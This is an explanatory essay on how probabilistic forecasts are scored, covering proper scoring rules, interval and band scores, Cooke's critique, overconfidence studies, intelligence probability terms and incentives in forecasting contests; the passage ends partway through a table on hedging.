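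### Sharpness subject to calibration

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) bases its method of evaluation on the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts must therefore be calibrated before their sharpness is compared. Oscar and Wendy fail this requirement because their 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 68 and 99.7 per cent of the time, respectively. Maya and Ines both meet it, and Ines ranks higher because her intervals are narrower.

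*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, an earlier conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), counts a method as sharp only if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast. Maya's would not qualify. She knows only how much the temperature usually varies, so her interval, though honest, is no shorter than one taken from a table of past temperatures.

The principle and the interval score agree about these four people, but they can disagree. Suppose Ines becomes overconfident and gives only ±0.6 around her daily estimate. Her hit rate falls to 68 per cent, so the principle would now rank her below Maya. Her expected interval loss rises to 3.20, still well below Maya's 4.13, so the score would still rank her above Maya. Under the score, good information can make up for poor calibration. The score's users and its best-known critic disagree mainly about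 whether it should.

### From one interval to a whole distribution

A single interval leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. The CRPS judges the whole distribution by adding up the Brier score over every threshold: whether the kitchen is finished within seven weeks, within eight, and so on. For a quantity that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

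F(*x*) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most *x*, *y* is the true value, and the second term is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the score to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler and note that it is strictly proper.

Three builders forecast how long the kitchen will take, in whole weeks. One says eight weeks. Another gives a 25 per cent chance to seven weeks, 50 per cent to eight and 25 per cent to nine. The third gives a 20 per cent chance to each week from six to ten.

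| Forecast | Kitchen takes 8 weeks | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight weeks" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven to nine | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| Six to ten | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

In the middle row, the builder gave 25 per cent to "within seven" weeks and 75 per cent to "within eight". If the kitchen takes nine weeks, both are false, and the losses add up to 0.25² + 0.75² ≈ 0.63. The flat "eight weeks" scores the number of weeks by which it was wrong, so the CRPS can compare a single number and a full distribution on one scale. The widest forecast does worst if the kitchen takes eight weeks and best if it takes nine or ten.

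### The Covid forecasts

In 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of American deaths and hospital admissions from many research teams. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* why the Hub asked for intervals. Earlier influenza contests had asked for probabilities for preset bins, but Covid counts differed so much between places and weeks that nobody could choose sensible bins in time. The Hub therefore asked each team for its median and eleven central intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent.

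The influenza contests that the US Centers for Disease Control ran under the name FluSight also show how an adjustment can break a scoring rule. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight used a version of the log score that, to measure practical accuracy, gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. Bracher and colleagues note that this version is improper. In the kitchen example, with a tolerance of one week either way, a builder who believes the chances of seven, eight and nine weeks are 25, 50 and 25 per cent expects a loss of 0.14 from reporting that belief, but no loss from claiming to be certain of eight weeks.

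For the Hub, Bracher and colleagues recommend the weighted interval score. With *m* for the median and *K* for the number of intervals, it is

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (α/2) × interval score at level α] / (*K* + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in each interval score, so a miss adds only the distance missed. The penalty for width is 45 per cent of the width for a 10 per cent interval but only 1 per cent for a 98 per cent interval, which everyone expects to be wide. With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted score approaches the CRPS. Users can also split the weighted score into penalties for width, predicting too high and predicting too low to see why one team beat another.

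The choice between the weighted interval score and the log score can decide whether the wider forecast wins. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, which they later treat as the number of hospital beds needed on a given day. The wider forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the narrower one has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The true number is 190, far above both means. Lower is better on both scores. The wider forecast gets the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The narrower forecast gets the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its numbers were generally nearer to 190.

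A hospital manager who wanted only a 5 per cent chance of running short would have prepared 118 beds using the wide forecast and 128 using the narrow one. Both were far too few, but 128 was closer to the number needed. Bracher and colleagues still accept that the log score may suit cases where a single badly misjudged forecast is very damaging, and that the CRPS can seem lenient there.

Epidemiologists have largely settled on the weighted interval score. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the "de facto standard" in the field, and *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses it too.

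### Roger Cooke's objections

Roger Cooke, a mathematician retired from Delft University of Technology, has long argued that a scoring rule can encourage honest forecasts without measuring their quality. He made this argument to epidemiologists in his 2022 *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

His simplest example is a forecaster who says 50 per cent for each of 100 coin tosses. That forecast has a Brier loss of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, so 100 heads in a row produces the same total as 50 heads and 50 tails, even though the forecast was plainly wrong in the first case and fine in the second. This is a fair objection to reading a score on its own, but a weaker one to using scores to compare people, since a rival who noticed the coin was biased would soon have a much lower loss.

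Cooke also finds the interval score's treatment of width strange. For a quantity equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the central 90 per cent interval has an expected loss of 0.95, the central 80 per cent interval 0.90, and the central 2 per cent interval 0.51. A forecaster free to choose the level would do best to choose one near zero. Someone who makes the absurd claim that the value has a 40 per cent chance of being exactly 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.83, which is lower than that of the honest 90 per cent interval. Cooke concedes that fixing the level at 90 per cent blocks the absurd claim, because the same answer then has an expected loss of 5. The Hub fixed its levels, so this objection applies to contests that let forecasters choose their own.

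The CRPS doesn't require choosing an interval level, and Cooke's objection to it in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (2022) is harder to dismiss. For the same quantity between 0 and 1, one expert spreads their probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The quantity falls outside the wider range 30 per cent of the time and outside the narrower one 60 per cent of the time, though each expert called such values impossible. Both forecasts have an expected CRPS of 0.197. Cooke concludes that narrowness has compensated for inaccuracy. That is partly true, but the narrower forecast is also correctly centred on 0.5, while the wider one is centred on 0.35. Both score worse than an honest forecast spread evenly from 0 to 1, which has an expected CRPS of 0.167.

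In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) compare two experts who forecast rain. Each expert uses ten probabilities, from 5 to 95 per cent, and gives each one on 100 days. One expert is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1 per cent of the days when the forecast was below 50 per cent and on 99 per cent of the days when it was above. On today's scale, the average Brier loss is 0.17 for the calibrated expert and 0.09 for the badly calibrated one.

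Nane and Cooke present this as a failure of the Brier score. But the badly calibrated expert has almost perfect resolution, like a stronger version of Helen in the earlier town, and anyone who can recalibrate the stated probabilities should prefer that expert. Calibration matters more for the use Cooke has in mind, where someone puts the stated probabilities straight into a risk calculation, as engineers often do with expert estimates.

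Another objection is that the CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100, and it makes no sense to add a loss in metres to a loss in micrograms. Epidemiologists partly avoid this by comparing models using ratios of their average losses, as *EpiFlow* does. The units cancel, but places with large counts still dominate each average.

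### The classical model

Cooke calls his alternative the classical model. It measures calibration and informativeness separately and then multiplies them. Experts state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of a set of questions from their field whose answers the analysts know. If an expert is calibrated, 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 per cent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 per cent above the 95th.

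The analysts compare the observed shares *s* with these expected shares *p* by calculating

2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

for *n* questions. They then find the probability that a calibrated expert would produce a mismatch at least this large by chance. That probability is the expert's statistical accuracy. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four ranges. The statistic is 0.89 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.83. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that only four of the ten lie inside the 90 per cent intervals, the statistic is 15.0 and the accuracy about 0.002.

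Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over a range slightly wider than the one covering all the experts' answers and the true value. It changes slowly, and halving it corresponds roughly to doubling the width of the 90 per cent interval. An expert whose statistical accuracy is 400 times lower than a colleague's is therefore unlikely to compensate with narrow intervals. Experts below a chosen accuracy cutoff get no weight. With the cutoff, honest answers give the best expected result as the number of questions grows. But most studies have only about ten questions, and Nane and Cooke say the approximation behind the accuracy test is "not very good" when questions are few.

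Nane and Cooke tested the approach on 49 past studies, with 526 experts and 6,761 forecasts whose true answers were known. They compared it with a modified CRPS that replaces each true value by its percentile in the expert's distribution, which removes the units. They used each method to weight the experts in a panel, then combined the weighted forecasts and checked the combined forecasts. The table gives medians across the studies.

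| Combined forecast | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Average percentage error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84 |
| Modified CRPS weights | 0.34 | 0.75 | 65 |
| Classical model, no cutoff | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65 |
| Classical model, weights set per question, best cutoff | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60 |
| The one expert with the smallest error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54 |

The classical model with the best cutoff is clearly ahead on statistical accuracy, but the researchers chose that cutoff using the same data and expect a modest drop on new questions. Without the cutoff, the classical model and the modified CRPS are close. The comparison also favours the classical model because it measures statistical accuracy and informativeness, which that model is designed to maximise.

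The people in the last row gave accurate medians but were far too sure of them. They had the smallest percentage errors and by far the most concentrated distributions, but in half the studies a calibrated expert would have had at most a 2 per cent chance of matching the truth as poorly as they did. Nane and Cooke suggest that placing a median near the truth is a different skill from judging how far off it might be.

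The comparison is also weaker evidence about the Covid scores than it seems, because the modified CRPS is not proper. Nane and Cooke, who discussed the score with Johannes Bracher, the lead author of the epidemic paper, acknowledge this in an endnote. The modified score can also reward wide forecasts. It is best when every true value falls exactly on the expert's median, and very wide distributions with sensible centres come close to that because every true value then sits near the 50th percentile. An underconfident expert can therefore beat a calibrated one. Nane and Cooke point out that underconfidence is rare among experts, so this may have changed few of their results. The ordinary CRPS and the weighted interval score do not have this fault because they penalise width.

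### People's intervals are too narrow

Experiments on ordinary judgement support Nane and Cooke's remark. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges around facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Far fewer of the ranges contained the truth than people expected, partly because people varied the width of their ranges from question to question, but mainly because the ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40 per cent as wide as they needed to be.

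If Maya's interval were only 40 per cent as wide, it would contain the truth 49 per cent of the time, and her expected interval loss would rise from 4.13 to 7.45. Many experiments have produced hit rates of about 49 per cent. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that 90 per cent intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

Expertise does not remove this overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv questioned students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals about both the university and the technology industry. On their own subject, people gave intervals that were centred closer to the truth, which raised the hit rate, but also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.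 The hit rate therefore can't distinguish the two groups, but an interval score would probably favour the experts for their narrower, better-centred intervals.

People may not fully believe the narrow ranges they give. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence nearly disappeared when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the answer instead of producing their own. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated*, cite a study that asked for 80 per cent intervals in two ways. When people gave a range directly, it contained the truth 39 per cent of the time. When they gave one number they were 90 per cent sure was below the truth and another they were 90 per cent sure was above it, the range contained the truth 57 per cent of the time. Changing the question removed almost half of the apparent overconfidence,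 though 57 per cent is still well short of 80.

One explanation is that people choose widths with a listener in mind. In three studies reported in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants ranked estimates and often preferred a narrow answer that missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. Yaniv and Foster describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and argue in a 1997 follow-up that it helps to explain the poor hit rates in earlier experiments.

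Preferring the narrow answer is not necessarily foolish. If the kitchen takes nine and a quarter weeks, the builder who said seven to nine was wrong and the builder who said four to sixteen was right. Yet under the interval score the narrow answer loses 7 and the wide one loses 12, so the answer the listener found more useful also scores better. If the kitchen takes ten weeks, the narrow answer still looks close, but its loss at the 90 per cent level rises to 22, while the wide answer's stays at 12.

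A commenter on the online version of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay says that most of these experiments also gave people no reason to be careful about width, and suspects that a general theoretical difficulty prevents researchers from rewarding honest intervals. Fissler and colleagues showed that this difficulty is real for the shortest interval, but researchers who ask for the central interval can pay people by the interval score.

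Better incentives might not be enough, because someone who is overconfident will expect a narrow interval to score well. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks the research shows that no mathematical correction works consistently, but that changing how people think about the question might help a lot. Haran's doctoral dissertation describes one such change. People give a probability for each segment of the whole range of possible values, so they have to consider values they would otherwise leave out. This method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

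### Scoring for practice

When scores are used to train people to give better intervals, the learners also have to understand them. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the rules behind Calibrate Your Judgment, an app that ClearerThinking.org built with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Users answer thousands of practice questions and see points after each one.

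Greenberg considered the interval score, reversed so that higher is better, and found that it confused people in testing. They could lose points even when their interval contained the answer, and they earned the same points whether the answer was at the edge of the interval or in the middle. Users who tried to admit ignorance by giving a huge range took a huge penalty, and one terrible answer could wipe out a long record of good ones.

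A logarithmic version of the interval score measures width and misses as ratios, which suits questions such as how many trees there are in the United States. It is strictly proper and unaffected by a change of units, which resolves one of Cooke's complaints, but it can't handle quantities that might be zero or negative. It also has the interval score's other drawbacks.

Greenberg therefore designed a "Distance" rule. When the truth *x* falls inside an interval from *L* to *U*, the user earns

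10 × 4(*U* − *x*)(*x* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*)² × 1/(1 + (*U* − *L*)/100)

The middle factor is 1 when the truth is at the centre and 0 at either end, and the last factor reduces the reward for wide intervals. An extremely wide interval gains or loses almost nothing. If the truth falls outside the interval, the user loses points in proportion to the miss, plus an amount that depends on the width, up to a limit of about 57. The app also stretches each interval slightly, so that an answer exactly on the edge earns a little. An "Order of Magnitude" rule does the same with ratios.

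Greenberg acknowledges that neither rule is proper, and accepts this in exchange for scores that make sense to users. He does not say whether the rules favour wide or narrow intervals, but an example can test the formula. Suppose a user's uncertainty about the date of a historical event follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. The honest 90 per cent interval runs 33 years either side of the best guess and earns 4.0 points on average. An interval of 45 years either side earns 4.2 points on average and contains the true date nearly 98 per cent of the time.

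Widening an interval earns more points here because it moves the truth closer to the centre, relative to the width. Most users start with intervals that are much too narrow, so encouraging wider ones may do little harm. Users who learned to maximise their points would become underconfident, but they could see this in the app's plot of how often their predictions come true.

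## Probabilities given in fixed bands

Some forecasters have a single probability in mind but are not allowed to publish it. A weather office may tell its staff to choose from a fixed list of bands, so an honest forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 27 per cent announces the band that contains it, "20 to 40 per cent".

Rounding works the same way. Mitchell and Ferro point out that a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10 per cent and says "20 per cent" is in effect announcing the band from 15 to 25 per cent.

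### A proper score for bands

Mitchell and Ferro call a rule for such forecasts proper if the band containing the forecaster's belief has an expected loss at least as low as that of any other band on the list. It is strictly proper if every other band does worse. For a band that runs from *a* to *b*, with *x* again for the outcome, their version of the Brier score is

Band score = (*x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*)

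The loss is therefore (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if it rains and *ab* if it stays dry. For someone who believes the chance of rain is *p*, the expected loss works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *a*)(*p* − *b*)

As with an exact forecast, the first part doesn't depend on the report. The second part is positive when *p* lies outside the band and negative when *p* lies inside it, because one bracket is then positive and the other negative. Reporting honestly therefore gives the lowest expected loss, however unequal the bands are.

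Many other rules qualify. Mitchell and Ferro show that under any strictly proper rule, moving a forecast up one band, across a boundary at *a*, lowers the loss by γ(1 − *a*) if the event happens and raises it by γ*a* if it does not. The rule's designer can set γ, a positive number, separately for each boundary. On average the move changes the loss by γ(*a* − *p*), so it helps only if *p* is above *a*. At a boundary of 5 per cent, the reward for being right must be 19 times the penalty for being wrong, while at 50 per cent the two must be equal. Mitchell and Ferro also derive band versions of the log and spherical scores, but only the Brier version reduces to such a short formula.

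### The midpoint trap

A method that looks easier is to score each band's midpoint with the ordinary Brier score. Suppose the first two bands are 0 to 5 and 5 to 40 per cent, with midpoints of 2.5 and 22.5, and a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 10 per cent.

| Method | Band announced | Loss if it rains | Loss if dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint Brier | 0 to 5 | 0.951 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
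| Midpoint Brier | 5 to 40 | 0.601 | 0.051 | 0.106 |
| Band score | 0 to 5 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Band score | 5 to 40 | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.075 |

Under the midpoint method, this forecaster does better by announcing "0 to 5 per cent", which they believe to be false, because their belief of 10 per cent is closer to that band's midpoint (2.5) than to the midpoint of the band that contains it (22.5). The same is true of every belief between 5 and 12.5 per cent.

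Mitchell and Ferro prove that the midpoint Brier score is proper only when all the bands are equally wide. With bands of 0 to 20 and 20 to 40, for example, the midpoints are 10 and 30. The better-scoring band changes halfway between them, at 20, which is also where the bands meet. When neighbouring bands differ in width, that point moves into the wider band by a quarter of the difference. If the bands meet at 5 and the upper one is 30 points wider, the point moves by 7.5, from 5 to 12.5.

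The midpoint method therefore favours narrow bands over wider neighbouring ones. The band score corrects this by subtracting a quarter of the band's squared width from the midpoint Brier loss. The subtraction only offsets a disadvantage and does not reward vagueness, since people who honestly use a wide band tend to hold beliefs further from its midpoint.

Mitchell and Ferro tested how often the midpoint method would lead forecasters to announce the wrong band. They took exact rain probabilities calculated by the British and Australian weather services, treated these as the forecasters' beliefs, and worked out which band each forecaster would announce if they knew the method would be used. Forecasters at Heathrow Airport, using the 15 unequal bands on the British list, would have announced the wrong band 5 per cent of the time when forecasting 12 hours ahead. At Perth Airport, with 13 unequal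 bands, the figure was 11.5 per cent. Across sites and forecast lengths, it ranged from roughly 0 to 15 per cent. The wrong band was always next to the right one, and the forecasters' measured skill hardly changed.

At Perth, all the false announcements were near the ends of the scale and too extreme. The Australian bands are 10 points wide over most of the scale but only 2.5 points wide at each end, so the midpoint method pulls forecasters towards near-certainty.

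Scoring each band in this list at a round number (0, 5, 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, 95 and 100) instead of its midpoint would make the ordinary Brier score proper. This works because each edge between bands lies halfway between two adjacent numbers in that series.

### Words with numbers attached

Intelligence services often label their bands with words, partly because words without set meanings can mislead. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the chance of toppling Fidel Castro was about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant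 the odds were favourable.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives American analysts a fixed set of seven probability terms, each with an alternative such as "remote" for "almost no chance". It gives no method for scoring them. The last column below shows which beliefs would make each term the best choice if an agency used the midpoint Brier score.

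| Term | Official band (%) | Midpoint | Best choice for beliefs of (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 | 3 | under 7.75 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 | 12.5 | 7.75–22.5 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 | 32.5 | 22.5–41.25 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 | 50 | 41.25–58.75 |
| Likely | 55–80 | 67.5 | 58.75–77.5 |
| Very likely | 80–95 | 87.5 | 77.5–92.25 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 | 97 | over 92.25 |

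Under the midpoint method, an analyst who thought the probability was 7 per cent would do best to write "almost no chance", which exaggerates their certainty. One who thought it was 42 per cent would do best to write "roughly even chance", which hedges. The method can thus encourage either fault, depending on where the list has its narrow bands, but the band score would encourage neither.

The British scale has gaps between its terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "highly unlikely" as about 10 to 20 per cent and "unlikely" as about 25 to 35. "Realistic possibility" ends just below 50, and "likely" starts at about 55. Defence Intelligence (2023), the branch of the Ministry of Defence that developed the original scale, says the gaps are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. But an analyst who believes the probability is exactly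 50 per cent, or 22, has no term that matches that belief. A scorer could solve this by placing a boundary in the middle of each gap, such as at 22.5 per cent, and then using the band score.

### What rounding costs

Readers lose information even when forecasters choose bands honestly. If a reader treats a band as its midpoint, the expected Brier loss rises by the squared distance between the midpoint and the forecaster's belief. For beliefs spread evenly across a band, the increase averages one-twelfth of the band's width squared, which is about 0.001 for a band 10 points wide and 0.02 for one 50 points wide.

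Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they are rounded into bands. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers gave exact percentages, and the researchers later rounded these to the midpoints of various bands, so the volunteers could not choose a band that didn't match their beliefs.

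The researchers tried four schemes: the ODNI list, seven equal bands, three equal bands, and two bands. The three bands represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The two bands represent phrases such as "we judge" or "we assess", which convey little more than that something is probably true. For each question, the researchers calculated how much rounding increased the average Brier loss. The table gives the mean increase across questions, and also the median for superforecasters, the most accurate 2 per cent of volunteers each year.

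| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Superforecasters | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI list | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three equal | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Using only two or three bands clearly discards useful information, even from untrained people working alone. With seven bands, most forecasters lose very little accuracy. A 0.7 per cent increase in the overall average loss of 0.153 is about 0.001.

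The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their original losses were small. Suppose one of them gives a 2 per cent chance to an event that does not happen, for a loss of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal bands changes it to about 7 per cent and raises the loss to 0.005. With three bands, the forecast becomes about 17 per cent and the loss 0.028. That is roughly 70 times the original loss, but still small beside the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The difference matters most to people who act on small risks, since they may take quite different precautions at 17 per cent than at 2 per cent.

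The ODNI list does better than seven equal bands for superforecasters because its narrow end bands preserve more of what they know about unlikely events. Unequal bands can therefore be sensible, provided the service scores them with a rule such as the band score.

### Objections to precision

Many intelligence professionals doubt that finer distinctions mean anything. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, who asks in a textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The researchers answered this in part with the tournament data. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of equal bands that caused no statistically detectable loss at the median. The average was 6.1. Seven bands were enough for most questions, but 42 per cent needed more.

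When the same test is applied to individuals, superforecasters could use 11.3 bands on average. People who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use more bands than others, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. People who answered more questions also appeared able to use more bands, but this may be partly because small losses are easier to detect in a longer record.

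Sceptics also worry that exact numbers encourage overconfidence, and some evidence supports them. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in the top and bottom of seven equal bands, rounding improved the median Brier loss for forecasters as a whole by 0.5 per cent and their median log score by 7.5 per cent. Rounding a forecast of 1 per cent up to 7 protects an overconfident person from a severe penalty. But for superforecasters, whose extreme forecasts were usually justified, rounding raised the median Brier loss by 32 per cent.

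Barbara Mellers, a co-author of the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting, using too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Co-author Jeffrey Friedman told the museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. The breakdown by band supports his claim for superforecasters, but not for the typical result among other forecasters.

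A former American analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that even seven bands are too many. The analyst says only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official framework. They propose four wider bands, which they expect to be easier to use and more accurate. A scale that analysts ignore is of little use, but the claim about accuracy is harder to accept because wider bands generally made forecasts less accurate in the tournament.

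The study did not randomly assign people to give numbers or choose words, so it can't show whether being asked for a number changes how people think. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts must already place a judgement on the number line before they can choose the right term. That is plausible for someone who follows the official list, but less so for someone who writes "likely" out of habit. The forecasters were also volunteers, and they forecast an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of events years away.

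Friedman and colleagues also replaced each band with the average of the forecasts that fell inside it, as an experienced reader might learn to do. Their findings held, so the results don't depend entirely on readers taking the midpoint.

### Why a wide band is no advantage

The band score seems to reward vagueness, because a list with a single band from 0 to 100 per cent would give zero loss whatever happened. Forecasters can't exploit this when someone else has fixed the list, but a service that wrote its own list could. The band score is therefore suitable for comparing forecasters who use the same list, but not people who choose their own ranges. To compare services with different lists, a scorer can convert the honestly chosen bands into numbers and apply the ordinary Brier score, as Friedman and colleagues did.

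When forecasters use the same list of bands, wide bands remove the advantage of being better informed. Suppose Anna can distinguish events that have a 25 per cent chance from events that have a 40 per cent chance, and the two kinds are equally common. Ben knows only that 32.5 per cent of them happen overall. With exact forecasts, Anna's expected Brier loss is 0.214 and Ben's is 0.219. On the ODNI list, both must write "unlikely" every time. If that is scored as the band's midpoint, 32.5 per cent, each has an expected loss of 0.219.

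## A forecasting contest with a prize

The proof that honest forecasters minimise their expected Brier loss assumes that they want only a low expected loss. An entrant in a contest may care more about finishing first, and a forecaster paid by score may prefer a steady income to a slightly higher but riskier one. Wanting to finish first usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, while risk aversion pushes them towards 50.

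### Football forecasts in York

The mathematics department at the University of York has run prediction tournaments for football's World Cup and European Championship for many years. Each entrant gives the probability of a win, a draw and a loss in every match (MacKay, 2025, *Who has the best probabilities?*). The department at first used a version of the Brier score, in which lower scores are better. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the three probabilities and the result, with 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the other two. Someone who gives Brazil a 50 per cent chance of winning, 30 of drawing and 20 of losing scores ½(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.19 if Brazil win. Someone who gives each outcome one third scores 0.33 whatever happens.

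MacKay, who teaches in the department, won the first tournament, for the 2010 World Cup, with back-of-the-envelope estimates. His average loss over the 64 matches was 0.298, compared with 0.333 for saying one third every time and 0.327 for quoting historical frequencies. The runner-up's average was 0.002 higher, or about 0.13 over all 64 matches. A single match could have reversed that, because if Brazil win, the entrant who said 50, 30 and 20 gains 0.14 on the one who said one third.

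It takes many questions for skill to outweigh luck in such contests. MacKay imagines yes-or-no questions whose true probability is 50 per cent. One forecaster always says 50, and a rival is always ten points off. The rival's expected Brier loss is only 0.01 higher, so the rival has a 16 per cent chance of scoring better after 100 questions and a 2 per cent chance after 400. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner of the World Cup tournament is almost certainly the best forecaster if the winning margin exceeds 0.02, which is ten times MacKay's own margin. He concludes that he probably got lucky, and that the leading entrants' ranks are uncertain by about three to five places either way.

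MacKay also admits to hedging. With a few matches left he was in the lead, and to protect it he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He then noticed that they were almost identical to the bookmakers'. The runner-up, his head of department, had been copying the bookmakers' odds all along. The gap between two forecasters can't change while they give the same probabilities, so MacKay's lead could hardly change.

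Entrants who are behind have the opposite incentive. After the department switched to the log score in 2014, MacKay reports, players went "all-in" near the end and finished with an infinite loss. The log score heavily penalizes a failed gamble, but that does little to deter someone who cares only about first place, since finishing last is no worse for them than finishing sixth.

### Ten entrants and one question

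Suppose ten people enter a contest with one yes-or-no question and one prize, and all of them believe there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is yes. If they all forecast 60 per cent, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them forecasts 100 per cent instead, that person wins alone if the answer is yes, so their chance of the prize rises to 60 per cent. Their expected Brier loss worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize doesn't depend on it. Changing to another strictly proper rule wouldn't help, because on a single yes-or-no question every such rule gives the best score to whoever put the highest probability on what happened.

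Against nine honest rivals, saying 61 would work just as well as saying 100. But someone who says 62 beats someone who says 61, so entrants who expect others to exaggerate say 100. If all ten do so, they tie again and each has a 10 per cent chance of winning, but anyone who switched to 0 would win alone 40 per cent of the time. The contest is stable when six people say 100 and four say 0, because nobody can then gain by changing their answer. Each still has a 10 per cent chance, the same as if everyone had been honest. None of the ten forecasts matches what the entrants believe, although the average is still 60.

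Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other. They find that such a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe. Well-calibrated people who compete will therefore look overconfident to anyone who takes their numbers at face value, but a reader who knows how strongly they are competing can correct for the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules modelled on sharing a business, much as Savage wanted to give the oil geologist a share in the company.

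People do exploit this in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on American college basketball run by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers therefore received forecasts designed to win prizes, and Landgraf spent effort modelling his rivals that he could have spent on predicting the games.

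### When the best forecaster hedges

When one forecaster is much better than the rest, that forecaster gains by hedging, however many questions the contest has. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Their proof contradicts a common belief, which they call folklore, that exaggeration no longer helps once a contest has enough questions.

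Suppose Joan and Peter compete on 20 unrelated questions. Joan can tell which answer to each question is more likely, and correctly gives it a 70 per cent chance. Peter knows nothing and says 50 per cent every time, so his average loss is exactly 0.25. The table shows how Joan does when she reports different probabilities for the more likely answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Joan says | Her expected Brier loss | Her chance of beating Peter |
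|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 70 (honest) | 0.210 | 83% |
| 60 | 0.220 | 92% |
| 51 | 0.246 | 95% |

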